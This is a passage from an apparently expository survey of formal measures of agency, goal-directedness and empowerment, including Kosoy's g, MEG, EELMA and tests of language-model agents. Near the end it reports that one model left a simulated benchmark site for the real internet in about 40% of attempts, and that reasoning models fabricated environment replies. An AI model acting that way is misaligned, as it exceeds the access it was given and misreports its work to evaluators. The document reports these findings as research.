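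Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this. They call their definition relative and say the resulting probability is subjective, reflecting the observer's biases and background knowledge. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. This position is reasonable, but it means a figure like 940 to 1 is meaningful only alongside the list of goals and devices used to compute it.

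### No comparison with people

The experiments have no independent right answers. The experimenter sets the triangle's moves in the simulator, and the researchers class the paths as agent-like or device-like by how they look. Orseau and colleagues wrote that testing how well their definition matches human judgements would be informative, but they left this for later, and nobody appears to have done it since.

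Such a study looks feasible, because people interpret moving shapes in very similar ways. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 participants judged what the shapes in 100 animations were trying to do and how they related to one another, with 20 people rating each animation. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two groups, the groups' average judgements of goals had a correlation of 0.92. A model that combines planning with simulated physics came closest to the human answers, and *Adventures in Flatland* reports that a similar model can explain human interpretations of such scenes. However, these studies are about which goal a shape has. To test the 2018 method, researchers would also have to ask whether a shape has a goal at all, and include shapes that merely drift or bounce.

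### Attempts with larger systems

Nobody appears to have applied the method itself to anything much larger than the grid. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, came closest, with a related ratio:

G(π) = (probability of getting policy π by optimising a random reward function) / (probability of getting π by choosing a policy at random)

They estimate this by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If it gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from a reward function, G is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Random policies replace the device mixture, which makes the calculation much easier but removes the most interesting alternative explanation. For example, random choices are very unlikely to produce running in circles, but a simple device explains that behaviour well.

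Xu and Rivera first used small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which optimised policies did less often. Their later results in Taxi, a simple game with 500 states, were inconclusive. In one test they scrambled 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops. This should have lowered its score, but the test failed.

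Their last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a small, long-outdated language model. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on only one or ten tokens per text. A classifier could tell these copies apart from their internal activations, even on a different set of problems. Sparse feedback therefore has a detectable effect on the model, but this is evidence about goals only if sparse feedback produces goal-directed models, which they assumed.

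Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid much like the one from 2018. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, but did not test a competing device description. In one version, the grid contained a useless key. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The 2018 method assumes that an agent's mistakes are spread evenly over all the wrong moves, so it would misjudge a system with such a consistent weakness. The model's accuracy also fell as the grids became larger and more crowded. This illustrates another problem with judging goals from behaviour, since a system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it.

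*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is the largest test of a similar idea, applied to beliefs. Smolin and Wilder asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. It explained roughly 60–90% of the variation for the most capable models and much less for weaker ones.

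This is good evidence that part of the intentional stance works for current language models. Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two numbers instead of one, but this did not detectably improve the predictions. They did not test a device description, such as a set of rules linking the wording of each question to the answer, so nobody knows whether it would have predicted better than the intentional description.

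## Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Orseau and colleagues' method gives a probability that a system is an agent. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure in bits, first in forum comments and later in a longer article. Both can be read as formal versions of Dennett's intentional stance, but Kosoy's measure also depends on how hard the system's goal is to achieve.

### Charging for the goal

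A contrived goal or belief can make any policy optimal, so being optimal for some goal is not enough to make a policy goal-directed.

Kosoy therefore penalizes complexity. A fixed limit, such as 100 bits for the goal, would be stricter on some reference machines than on others, so she compares the complexity of the goal and beliefs with that of the policy. If a simple goal and simple beliefs explain a much more complex policy, they describe the system efficiently.

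Formally, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and beliefs ζ such that

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g, for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π

The goal U gives a score to every possible history of actions and observations, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. The beliefs ζ give probabilities for what the agent will observe. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far these beliefs are from the universal prior ζ₀. π′ ranges over all policies whose expected score under U and ζ is at least as high as that of π.

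Comparing a policy with its rivals prevents useless complexity from raising g. Suppose a chess program breaks ties between equally good moves by using a 10,000-bit list of random digits. The list makes the program more complex, but a rival without it plays just as well, so the list does not raise g.

The table gives made-up numbers for three policies. The first is a list of 1,000 left-or-right choices, each made by tossing a coin.

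| Policy | Goal | Bits for goal and beliefs | Bits for the simplest policy that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss list | "Follow this list" | 1,020 | 1,000 | −20 |
| Always go left | "Go left" | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| Skilled planner | "Reach the exit" | 150 | 400 | 250 |

A goal that only encodes the coin-toss list has to contain the whole list, so it is no shorter than the list itself. The list's g is therefore about zero.

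The second row shows that a short description does not imply a goal. "Reach the exit" is short and describes good behaviour in a maze of any size, while a list of moves gets longer as the maze grows. "Always go left" is also short, but it gets a low g because a policy is always one of its own rivals, so g can exceed K(π) by at most a constant.

### A loophole in the beliefs

Kosoy intended the penalty on beliefs to stop anyone from encoding the policy in the beliefs instead of the goal, but the original version does not prevent this. Suppose the beliefs assign a weight of 0.1% to the universal prior and 99.9% to a trap, which gives full reward for following the coin-toss list and nothing after any other move. With the usual definition of the divergence, D(ζ₀‖ζ) is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however complicated the trap is. The goal can be "collect reward", which takes perhaps 20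 bits to describe, yet only the full list does as well. The coin-toss list would therefore get a g of about 970.

Kosoy's later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), avoids this problem:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum again covers every policy that does at least as well as π. M is a universal machine, and the agent's beliefs are the universal prior built on M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both the goal and the machine. A machine with the trap built in has to contain the list, so describing it takes about 1,000 bits and the advantage disappears.

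### Why the unbounded version needs an uncomputable prior

A general planning program, like the interpreter that limits Orseau and colleagues' odds, adds only a fixed number of bits to the number needed to describe a goal and beliefs. If such a program could always find the best policy, the skilled planner in the table would have a rival of little more than 150 bits, and g could never be large.

Kosoy at first concluded that the measure had to account for computing resources. She then noticed that this was unnecessary, because the universal prior is uncomputable and no program can in general work out the best policy for it. AIXI, for example, has an infinite g because no program matches its performance. The measure's uncomputability is essential, because with computable beliefs and unlimited computing time, every policy would score close to zero.

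A discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates this. A policy that an n-state machine can carry out has a g of at most roughly n log n bits. For 1,000 states, that is about 10,000 bits for each possible observation. A commenter suggested that the true limit might be far lower, because a short program could try all machines of that size and copy the best one. Kosoy replied that the program could not identify the best one, because measuring performance involves the universal prior. It could do better if it contained some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, but those digits would add to its length.

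Another commenter argued that some extremely capable agents would get a low g. One example is a program that approximates AIXI and improves as its computation limit, n, increases. The Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height, can specify an enormous n in very few bits. If the general algorithm takes C bits and the function's input is k, the agent's g is at most about 2C + log₂ k. With C = 1,000 and k = 1,000, the bound is about 2,010 bits, although the agent would be far more capable than anything anyone could build.

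The commenter presented this as a heuristic argument, not a proof. Kosoy accepted the point and said it was why she expected the unbounded version to be only a toy model.

### Five prices

Kosoy's bounded version replaces K with a complexity, C, that includes computing costs. A program P first builds a circuit R, and the circuit then chooses the actions. For a trained system, P corresponds to training and R to the finished network. Five quantities contribute to C:

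- the length of P
- the size of R, which reflects the computation needed for each action
- the memory R needs
- the running time of P
- the memory P needs.

C is a weighted sum of these quantities, and the coefficient of length is normally 1. C uses the logarithms of the size of R and the running time of P, just as Levin's Kt uses the logarithm of running time. The prior also changes, so that an environment of complexity C has a weight proportional to 2^-C.

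Suppose that 50,000 bytes of code train a chess program whose network takes up a billion bytes, and that 100 bytes are enough to check for checkmate. The trained program's K is at most about 400,000 bits, because a short program can rerun the training. If training takes 10^20 steps, a weight of 1 on time adds only 66 bits. Memory adds much more, because the network alone fills 8 billion bits, and even a weight of 0.001 per bit adds 8 million to C.

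Kosoy leaves the weights in the complexity measure open, although she suggests that raising them can reduce g by at most a constant. The example shows that they can change the complexity of a real system by a factor of 20. Calculating g would also require finding the least complex policy that plays as well, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Does g depend on the reference machine?

Kosoy presents g as an improvement on Υ, whose rankings can change completely with the reference machine. Critics of Υ rigged it by choosing a machine that favoured a particular environment, and the formula had no penalty for this. In the 2023 version of g, rigging M increases K(U, M). All program lengths are still measured on one fixed machine, but the invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice.

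Within this limit, finite values of g can still change substantially. Suppose two machines can each run the other's programs with a 500-bit interpreter. Switching between them can change K(π′) by up to 500 bits and K(U, M) by up to 500 bits in the opposite direction, so g can change by up to 1,000 bits. An infinite g stays infinite, and a g of a million changes by at most 0.1%. But a policy with a g of 800 on one machine might score zero on the other, and the ranking of two policies can reverse if their scores are less than 2,000 bits apart.

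These are upper limits, and similar machines may agree much more closely. Still, the approximation of AIXI in the commenter's example scored at most about 2,010 bits. If g is this low even for extremely capable agents, much of the range that matters could be within the uncertainty. The advantage of g over Υ is therefore mostly for very large values.

An agent can also have a high g without performing well in our world, because a high g means only that some goal and some beliefs make the policy hard to match. A player that is brilliant at losing chess games could score as highly as one brilliant at winning them, and an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could score highly if it acted on them skilfully. Υ rates performance across environments, so the two measures are not direct substitutes.

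### Proofs, conjectures and retractions

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties of g as easy to check, without printing proofs:

- AIXI has an infinite g.
- A computable policy's g is at most about K(π).
- Computable policies can have an arbitrarily high g.
- Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant.

The second follows immediately because every policy counts as one of its own rivals. It lets Kosoy interpret g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

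It also means that nobody can certify a very high g for a particular program. A proof that g exceeds a million would prove that K(π) is at least about a million, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof once the number is large enough. Upper bounds are much easier to prove, because any short program for the policy provides one.

Kosoy conjectures that intelligence rarely arises by chance. A random process can easily produce complex policies, since most strings are nearly incompressible, but under the conjecture their average g stays below roughly the complexity of the process itself. If this is false, g does not distinguish agency from randomness. The conjecture fails for the first version of the measure, because its loophole gives high scores to lists of coin tosses. It remains open for the 2023 version.

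Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued that inferring an agent's preferences from behaviour alone is essentially impossible, because too many goals fit. Kosoy also conjectured, in the fifth item of a list of open problems, that this changes for highly intelligent policies. If two pairs of goals and beliefs both explain such a policy well, then acting on the second pair should achieve nearly as much of the first goal as acting on the first pair. Kosoy soon added that the formal statement was probably false, though another version might work.

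The 2023 article instead conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI for two goals, the goals are equivalent near every possible history, up to a change of scale. A commenter asked about Go, where changing the value of a strange position from −1 to −1.01 should not affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. A goal can change arbitrarily after an action that the policy never takes, and the policy will still be optimal. The article now says that other versions might be true.

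Kosoy also asked how much computation it takes to evaluate g, either by querying a policy or by reading its program. Nobody appears to have published an answer, even for the bounded version.

### An agent detector

By 2023, the measure had been renamed the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) and was part of a plan for building safe AI. Kosoy first called the plan PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and later Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would find all the agents, identify its user among them, and infer what the user wants. It would then choose the policy that best serves the user's goals, averaged over the hypotheses.

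A separate theory, set out in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, would determine which computations the universe is running, and g would determine which of those computations are agents. In a later review of that work, Kosoy wrote that PreDCA depends critically on the theory.

Kosoy acknowledges a dilemma in inferring the user's goals. The inference is presumably exact only as g becomes infinite, but an agent with infinite g already acts optimally and needs no help. For a user with finite g, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. Kosoy proposes giving the AI some other advantage, such as faster hardware or the ability to run computations that the user cannot.

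When other researchers planned a demonstration in an artificial setting, Kosoy advised them to start with theorems. She was fairly optimistic that the definition of g was close to correct, but thought its details were debatable. She also warned that, because of the risks, no one should build versions that could compete with neural networks until the theory was much more developed.

The wider research programme has continued, and *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to a call for applicants for her mentorship from January 2026. But the measure does not seem to be a priority. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal, lists three main focus areas for Kosoy's group, and the agency measure is not among them. The three areas are how learning can exploit the world's modular structure, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between several agents.

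### A classifier in place of the measure

Xu and Rivera point out that Kosoy's formula requires a search over all goals and universal machines. The table compares g with their own measure, G, the ratio they estimate with a classifier.

| | Kosoy's g | Xu and Rivera's G |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The single goal that gives the highest score | Many randomly chosen reward functions |
| Charge for a complex goal | Its length in bits | None, or a preference for rewards in few places |
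| Beliefs | Any universal prior, at a cost | None, because the environment is known |
| Comparison | The simplest policy that does as well | Policies drawn from a different random process |
| Computing costs | Included in the bounded version | Not included |

Their first experiment used 10,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. In every state, one action left the agent where it was. Xu and Rivera calculated the best policy for half of the problems and picked a random policy for the other half. They gave the classifier features such as how long a policy took to enter a loop and how many states it could reach directly from those it visited. Combining features improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points over using them separately, and a small neural network did little better than a simple logistic model.

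These problems are too small to test g. A policy is a list of ten choices among four actions, which takes 20 bits. Given the problem, g therefore cannot exceed 20 bits plus a constant, and that constant could easily be larger than 20. The classifier can detect that a policy is good at collecting some reward, but a policy this short can hardly be more complex than its goal.

The closest thing to Kosoy's penalty for complexity is sparse reward, where only some transitions between states give any reward. Sparsity is a rough form of simplicity. Specifying one rewarded transition out of 40 takes far less information than specifying 40 separate rewards, but the rule "every transition gives a reward of 1" is also short, and it isn't sparse.

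Xu and Rivera tried to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, but their classifier was not good enough, which they blame on its design and features. The samples may also have been too similar. The number of rewarded transitions was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40, so the "sparse" problems had rewards on about half of their transitions on average.

The experiment with Llama-2-7B resembles Kosoy's idea even less. The classifier distinguished copies trained with sparse feedback from those trained with dense feedback, and it ranked the copies in the expected order, with the ten-token copies between the one-token and all-token copies.

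All the copies had the same objective, predicting the correct token, so the classifier was not comparing simple goals with complicated ones. The copies may also have differed in more than the amount of feedback. Xu and Rivera describe the chosen tokens as random, but they also describe code that selects the last tokens, which tend to contain the answer in a mathematics problem.

G keeps Kosoy's broad idea that optimised behaviour should score higher than random behaviour, but drops the comparison between the complexity of a goal and the complexity of achieving it. A closer substitute would fix a goal, such as winning at chess, and search for the smallest program or network that plays as well as the system under test. The size of that program or network, minus the complexity of the goal and beliefs, would be an upper bound on the system's g for that goal.

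## Maximum entropy goal-directedness and empowerment

Most of the measures so far depend on Kolmogorov complexity, K, or a close relative, which keeps contrived goals and environments from dominating the result. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and empowerment use neither. MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's actions, and empowerment measures how much a system's actions can affect what it later observes. A computer can calculate both exactly in a small world, but larger worlds can require too much computation.

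### The mouse and the cheese

Like the comparison of agents and devices, MEG starts from Dennett's intentional stance. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) explain MEG with the example of a mouse and some cheese, which is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

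A mouse that wants cheese can still make mistakes, so the goal alone does not determine how often it will succeed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of skill. For each average utility a mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. In this example, these policies have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

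When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it gets the cheese. The table scores three values of β by the average logarithm of the probability each gives to the real mouse's moves. A score closer to zero means a better prediction.

| β | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 0.69 | 80% | −0.50 |
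| 2 | 98% | −0.82 |

The last model predicts worse than random guessing because it assigns very low probability to the mouse's mistakes. MEG is the best model's advantage over random guessing, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

With several decisions, the advantages add up:

MEG(π) = max over β of Σ [average of ln π_β(action) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]

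The result measures how strongly the evidence favours the cheese hypothesis over random movement. Ten choices like the mouse's would typically favour the cheese hypothesis by about 7 to 1. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they can provide more evidence.

Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a β of −0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such a mouse is as unlikely to be moving at random as one that seeks the cheese. They mention that a minus sign could mark the difference, much as Alexander and Hutter distinguish signed from unsigned scores.

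### Finding the best goal

When the goal is known, the algorithm only has to find β. It starts with a guess and works backwards from the last step, calculating how likely an agent with that β would be to take each action in each state. It then compares this agent's average utility with the real system's. If the real system does better, the algorithm raises β; otherwise it lowers β. The fit has a single peak, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at the wrong value.

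When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. In that case, the algorithm adjusts the network as well as β, and it can get stuck on a utility function that scores below the maximum. The result is therefore a lower bound on MEG, and a low score may only mean that the search failed.

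A tester needs more than a recording of the system's behaviour. The general definition uses a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables affect which others. The tester marks some of these variables as decisions and others as possible targets. For ordinary step-by-step environments, the algorithms don't need the diagram, but they have to run other policies in the environment. This is easy in a simulator but may be impossible for a system working in a company or hospital.

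The calculation covers every state, and the number of states grows quickly as objects are added. An agent alone on a grid of 40 squares has 40 possible positions. Adding three different movable boxes gives about 2.2 million arrangements, and the algorithm has to go through them again after every adjustment. MacDermott and colleagues expect exact calculation to be intractable in complex environments.

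### What replaces the penalty for complexity

Orseau and colleagues, like Kosoy, penalise the goal "do exactly this" for its length. MacDermott and colleagues instead exclude the system's own actions from the target variables. For example, the mouse's goal can concern the cheese but not the direction the mouse moves.

This avoids K, but the score then depends heavily on which variables the tester chooses. If a language model's own text were the target, any model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would get the maximum score. If the tester leaves out the variable the system is optimizing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that finding no evidence does not prove the system has no goal.

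The variables don't have to reach far into the future. If the mouse's actions can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the mouse must be at least as goal-directed towards some outcome tomorrow as towards its goal for next week. A tester can therefore detect a long-term goal from its early effects, but may not be able to tell from those effects alone whether tomorrow's outcome is the mouse's real goal or only a step towards a later one.

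MEG also does not penalise simple behaviour. If the only actions in a corridor are left and right, a device that always goes left scores close to the maximum for the goal "be at the left end", because this is practically the only good policy for that goal. Kosoy's measure would give the device a score near zero, but MEG, like Xu and Rivera's ratio, compares the goal only with random behaviour.

An earlier method, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, detects agents by checking whether they adapt when their environment changes. MacDermott and colleagues object that it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that in the mouse example this answer depends on whether the diagram labels certain variables as "mechanisms". MEG removes that dependence but does not test for adaptation. It is calculated only from situations the system actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different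 scores if a different first move leads them into different situations.

### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent up an extra square. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

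In one experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy but sometimes chose actions at random. The table also includes the fully optimal policy, from another experiment.

| Share of random choices | MEG for the real goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the agent becomes more random, as they should. But the score for the real goal drops from 37.8 to 2.4 with only 10% random choices, probably because MEG treats worse mistakes as less likely. When this agent acts at random, it is as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless detour, and MEG can only fit that behaviour with a low β. Orseau and colleagues' model, which spreads mistakes evenly over the wrong moves, would have fitted this agent much better. A large part of the score therefore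 depends on an assumption about how agents make mistakes.

In the first row, the search for an unknown goal produced a lower score than the real goal. If the network could represent the real goal, the best score should have been at least 37.8, so the search failed to find it even on a grid of 40 squares.

The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the real goal fell to 18.9, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to succeed. The score for the best goal found stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than its real goal did.

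### Counting options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in a 2005 paper, *Empowerment*, as a general quantity that animals and robots might try to increase. It does not require guessing a goal. Their examples include the board game Othello, where having more moves is usually an advantage, and money in the bank, which gives a person more options.

They treat the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions and "receives" whatever its sensors detect afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the greatest amount of information about the actions that could show up in the sensors:

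E = max I(actions; later observation), over all ways of choosing the actions

I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. If an agent can press one of two buttons, each of which turns on a different light, its empowerment is 1 bit. If a fault turns on the wrong light 10% of the time, the agent's empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, and if the light is random regardless of the button pressed, it is 0.

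Without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, describe a maze of 10 by 10 squares where an agent senses only its own position and can move in four directions or stay put. With five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it can reach 46.

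The table shows the same calculation for an endless grid without walls.

| Steps | Action sequences | Squares within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 221 | 7.79 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 841 | 9.72 |

On this grid, a program can avoid listing the sequences by finding the squares reachable within one step, then two, and so on. No such general shortcut exists when outcomes are random, because each sequence has its own spread of outcomes. The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts with all sequences equally likely, then repeatedly raises the probability of those with the most distinctive outcomes until the information stops increasing. The result converges to the exact capacity, but the algorithm has to handle every sequence, and each extra step multiplies their number by five.

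Two ways to save time are to extend only the few most useful short action sequences and to simplify the world. According to *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), the capacity of channels with continuous values is generally unknown except in a few special cases, such as linear channels with bell-curve noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this special case by treating the effects of actions as approximately linear. This makes the calculation fast, but the result is the empowerment in the simplified world.

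### Too much power and too little

A longer horizon can make empowerment less useful, even when there is enough compute to calculate it. With 100 steps, an agent can reach every square of the 10 by 10 maze from any starting point, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits in a dead end and at a central crossing alike. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that can do everything have no reason to prefer one position to another.

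Empowerment depends just as much on the agent's sensors. Suppose an agent can push a box in the middle of an open grid. If it senses only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If it also senses the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, although it can do the same things in both cases. Empowerment is therefore underspecified until someone chooses a horizon and a set of sensors.

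Empowerment also doesn't measure how well an agent acts. The formula uses the best possible way of choosing actions, so a skilled robot and an identical robot that never moves have the same empowerment in the same place. To compare the robots' minds, the formula would have to use the actions they actually choose.

### Estimates from a trained network

For large worlds, researchers use variational estimates, which replace the exact probabilities with those computed by a trained network. Suppose an agent picks one of eight action sequences at random, so the choice has 3 bits of uncertainty. The network takes the outcome as input and assigns a probability to each sequence. If it typically assigns 1/2 to the sequence the agent picked, at most 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the outcome must carry at least 2 bits of information about the choice.

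A better network or a different way of picking the sequences might give a higher estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound on empowerment, apart from sampling error. A low value may mean that the agent has little control or that the network is inaccurate. File compressors similarly give only a bound on K, though it is an upper bound.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted the idea to agents that read and write text. They measure "effective empowerment", which uses the actions an agent actually takes:

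effective empowerment = average of log₂ [P(future state | state, action) / P(future state | state)]

If an agent clicks two links equally often and they lead to separate parts of a website, it scores 1 bit at that choice. If it always clicks the same link, it scores 0, even if that link is the right one. The agents therefore need a variety of tasks to produce useful data, although the estimator never uses the goals or rewards.

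Their program, EELMA, first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. It then learns to pick out the true future from a set of decoys, once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without. Its estimate is the difference between the two scores. Each score comes from training on a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. For example, the estimates for failed attempts to type a password averaged −0.11 bits, although the true value can never be negative.

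In small games, Song and colleagues could check EELMA's estimates against direct counts, and found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions of the game states, counting became much less accurate because it treated each wording as a new state. Its typical error in a gridworld was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for EELMA.

The method needs little computation. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor, and the method added about 5% to the cost of running the agents on a web-browsing benchmark. Most of the saving comes from not searching for the best way to act.

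### Empowerment and success on the web

Song and colleagues expected empowerment to track average performance. A theorem by Vivek Myers and colleagues supports this, but it assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states and that the agent is approximately rational. Rewards in real tasks are not spread evenly, since few people want a web page to show an error message.

They tested four models, all long superseded, on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. The reward was higher when an agent finished in fewer steps. In three of the benchmark's four areas, the correlation between empowerment and reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. Across all 16 combinations of model and area, it was 0.39. The table gives some of the results.

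| Area | Model | Tasks solved | Reward | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 0.032 | 0.42 |
| | GPT-4o | 14.4% | 0.063 | 0.51 |
| | o3 | 12.2% | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 |
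| | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o has the highest empowerment on every site and the highest reward on Reddit and GitLab. Empowerment and reward agree less closely among the lower-ranked models. On Reddit, o3 solved more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly lower empowerment. In Shopping, GPT-4o had the highest empowerment but solved the fewest tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

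The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, had fairly high empowerment on Reddit but performed poorly. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the simulated site for the real internet, where it found many new pages but none of the answers.

Another test used customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. On the airline tasks, larger Qwen models had higher empowerment and rewards. On the shop tasks, of which the models passed only 3–7%, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented many different invalid commands and got a variety of error messages.

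Empowerment still did better than simpler statistics, such as the variety of states an agent visits, which had a correlation with reward of only 0.16 on WebArena and −0.71 in customer service. Empowerment may also be useful for monitoring. When Song and colleagues made agents find a password to reach a shop's administration pages, estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for valid login entries and −0.09 for invalid ones, even though the estimator was given no information that logging in mattered.

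### Able but not trying

A low score on any of these measures may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of effort, which is why Arghal and colleagues examined their model's internal activations as well as its moves. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring ability first:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

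In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues use the errors from that test to simulate the towers the model would build if it measured as carefully as it can. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the real ones 16 cm, the model would score 0.5.

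This means a model with poor abilities can get a full score by using them fully. Everitt, who also worked on MEG, and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or build towers despite random disruptions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but moved on after taking one per block. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

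The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this ranking also broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that makes equally little effort on both will appear to have low ability and full goal-directedness. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring in order to be brief, and would still get a low goal-directedness score. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often fabricated the environment's replies, so their results provide little evidence about current systems.

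### What giving up generality bought

These measures don't depend on a reference machine, and MEG for a known goal is the same every time. With an unknown goal, MEG depends on the network's random initialization, but in CliffWorld this usually changed the result by only a few per cent. EELMA is noisier. Three training runs on the same Reddit data estimated GPT-4o-mini's empowerment at 0.37, 0.43 and 0.47 bits, enough variation to change its rank relative to o3.

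The tester's choices can change the results much more, as they did for the measures based on K. But it is far easier to argue about whether a robot's sensors should include the position of a box than about whether one universal machine is more natural than another. The choices also have to suit the system, so scores from different environments are rarely comparable. For example, an agent with 0.5 bits of empowerment on a website and one with 0.5 bits in a maze need not have similar abilities.

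The clearest gain is that researchers can measure an approximation's error. Song and colleagues could compare their estimates with exact values for small games, whereas nobody can compare an AIQ score with the true Υ. The small-game check would have exposed an estimator that failed even in simple cases, though it doesn't guarantee accuracy on real websites.

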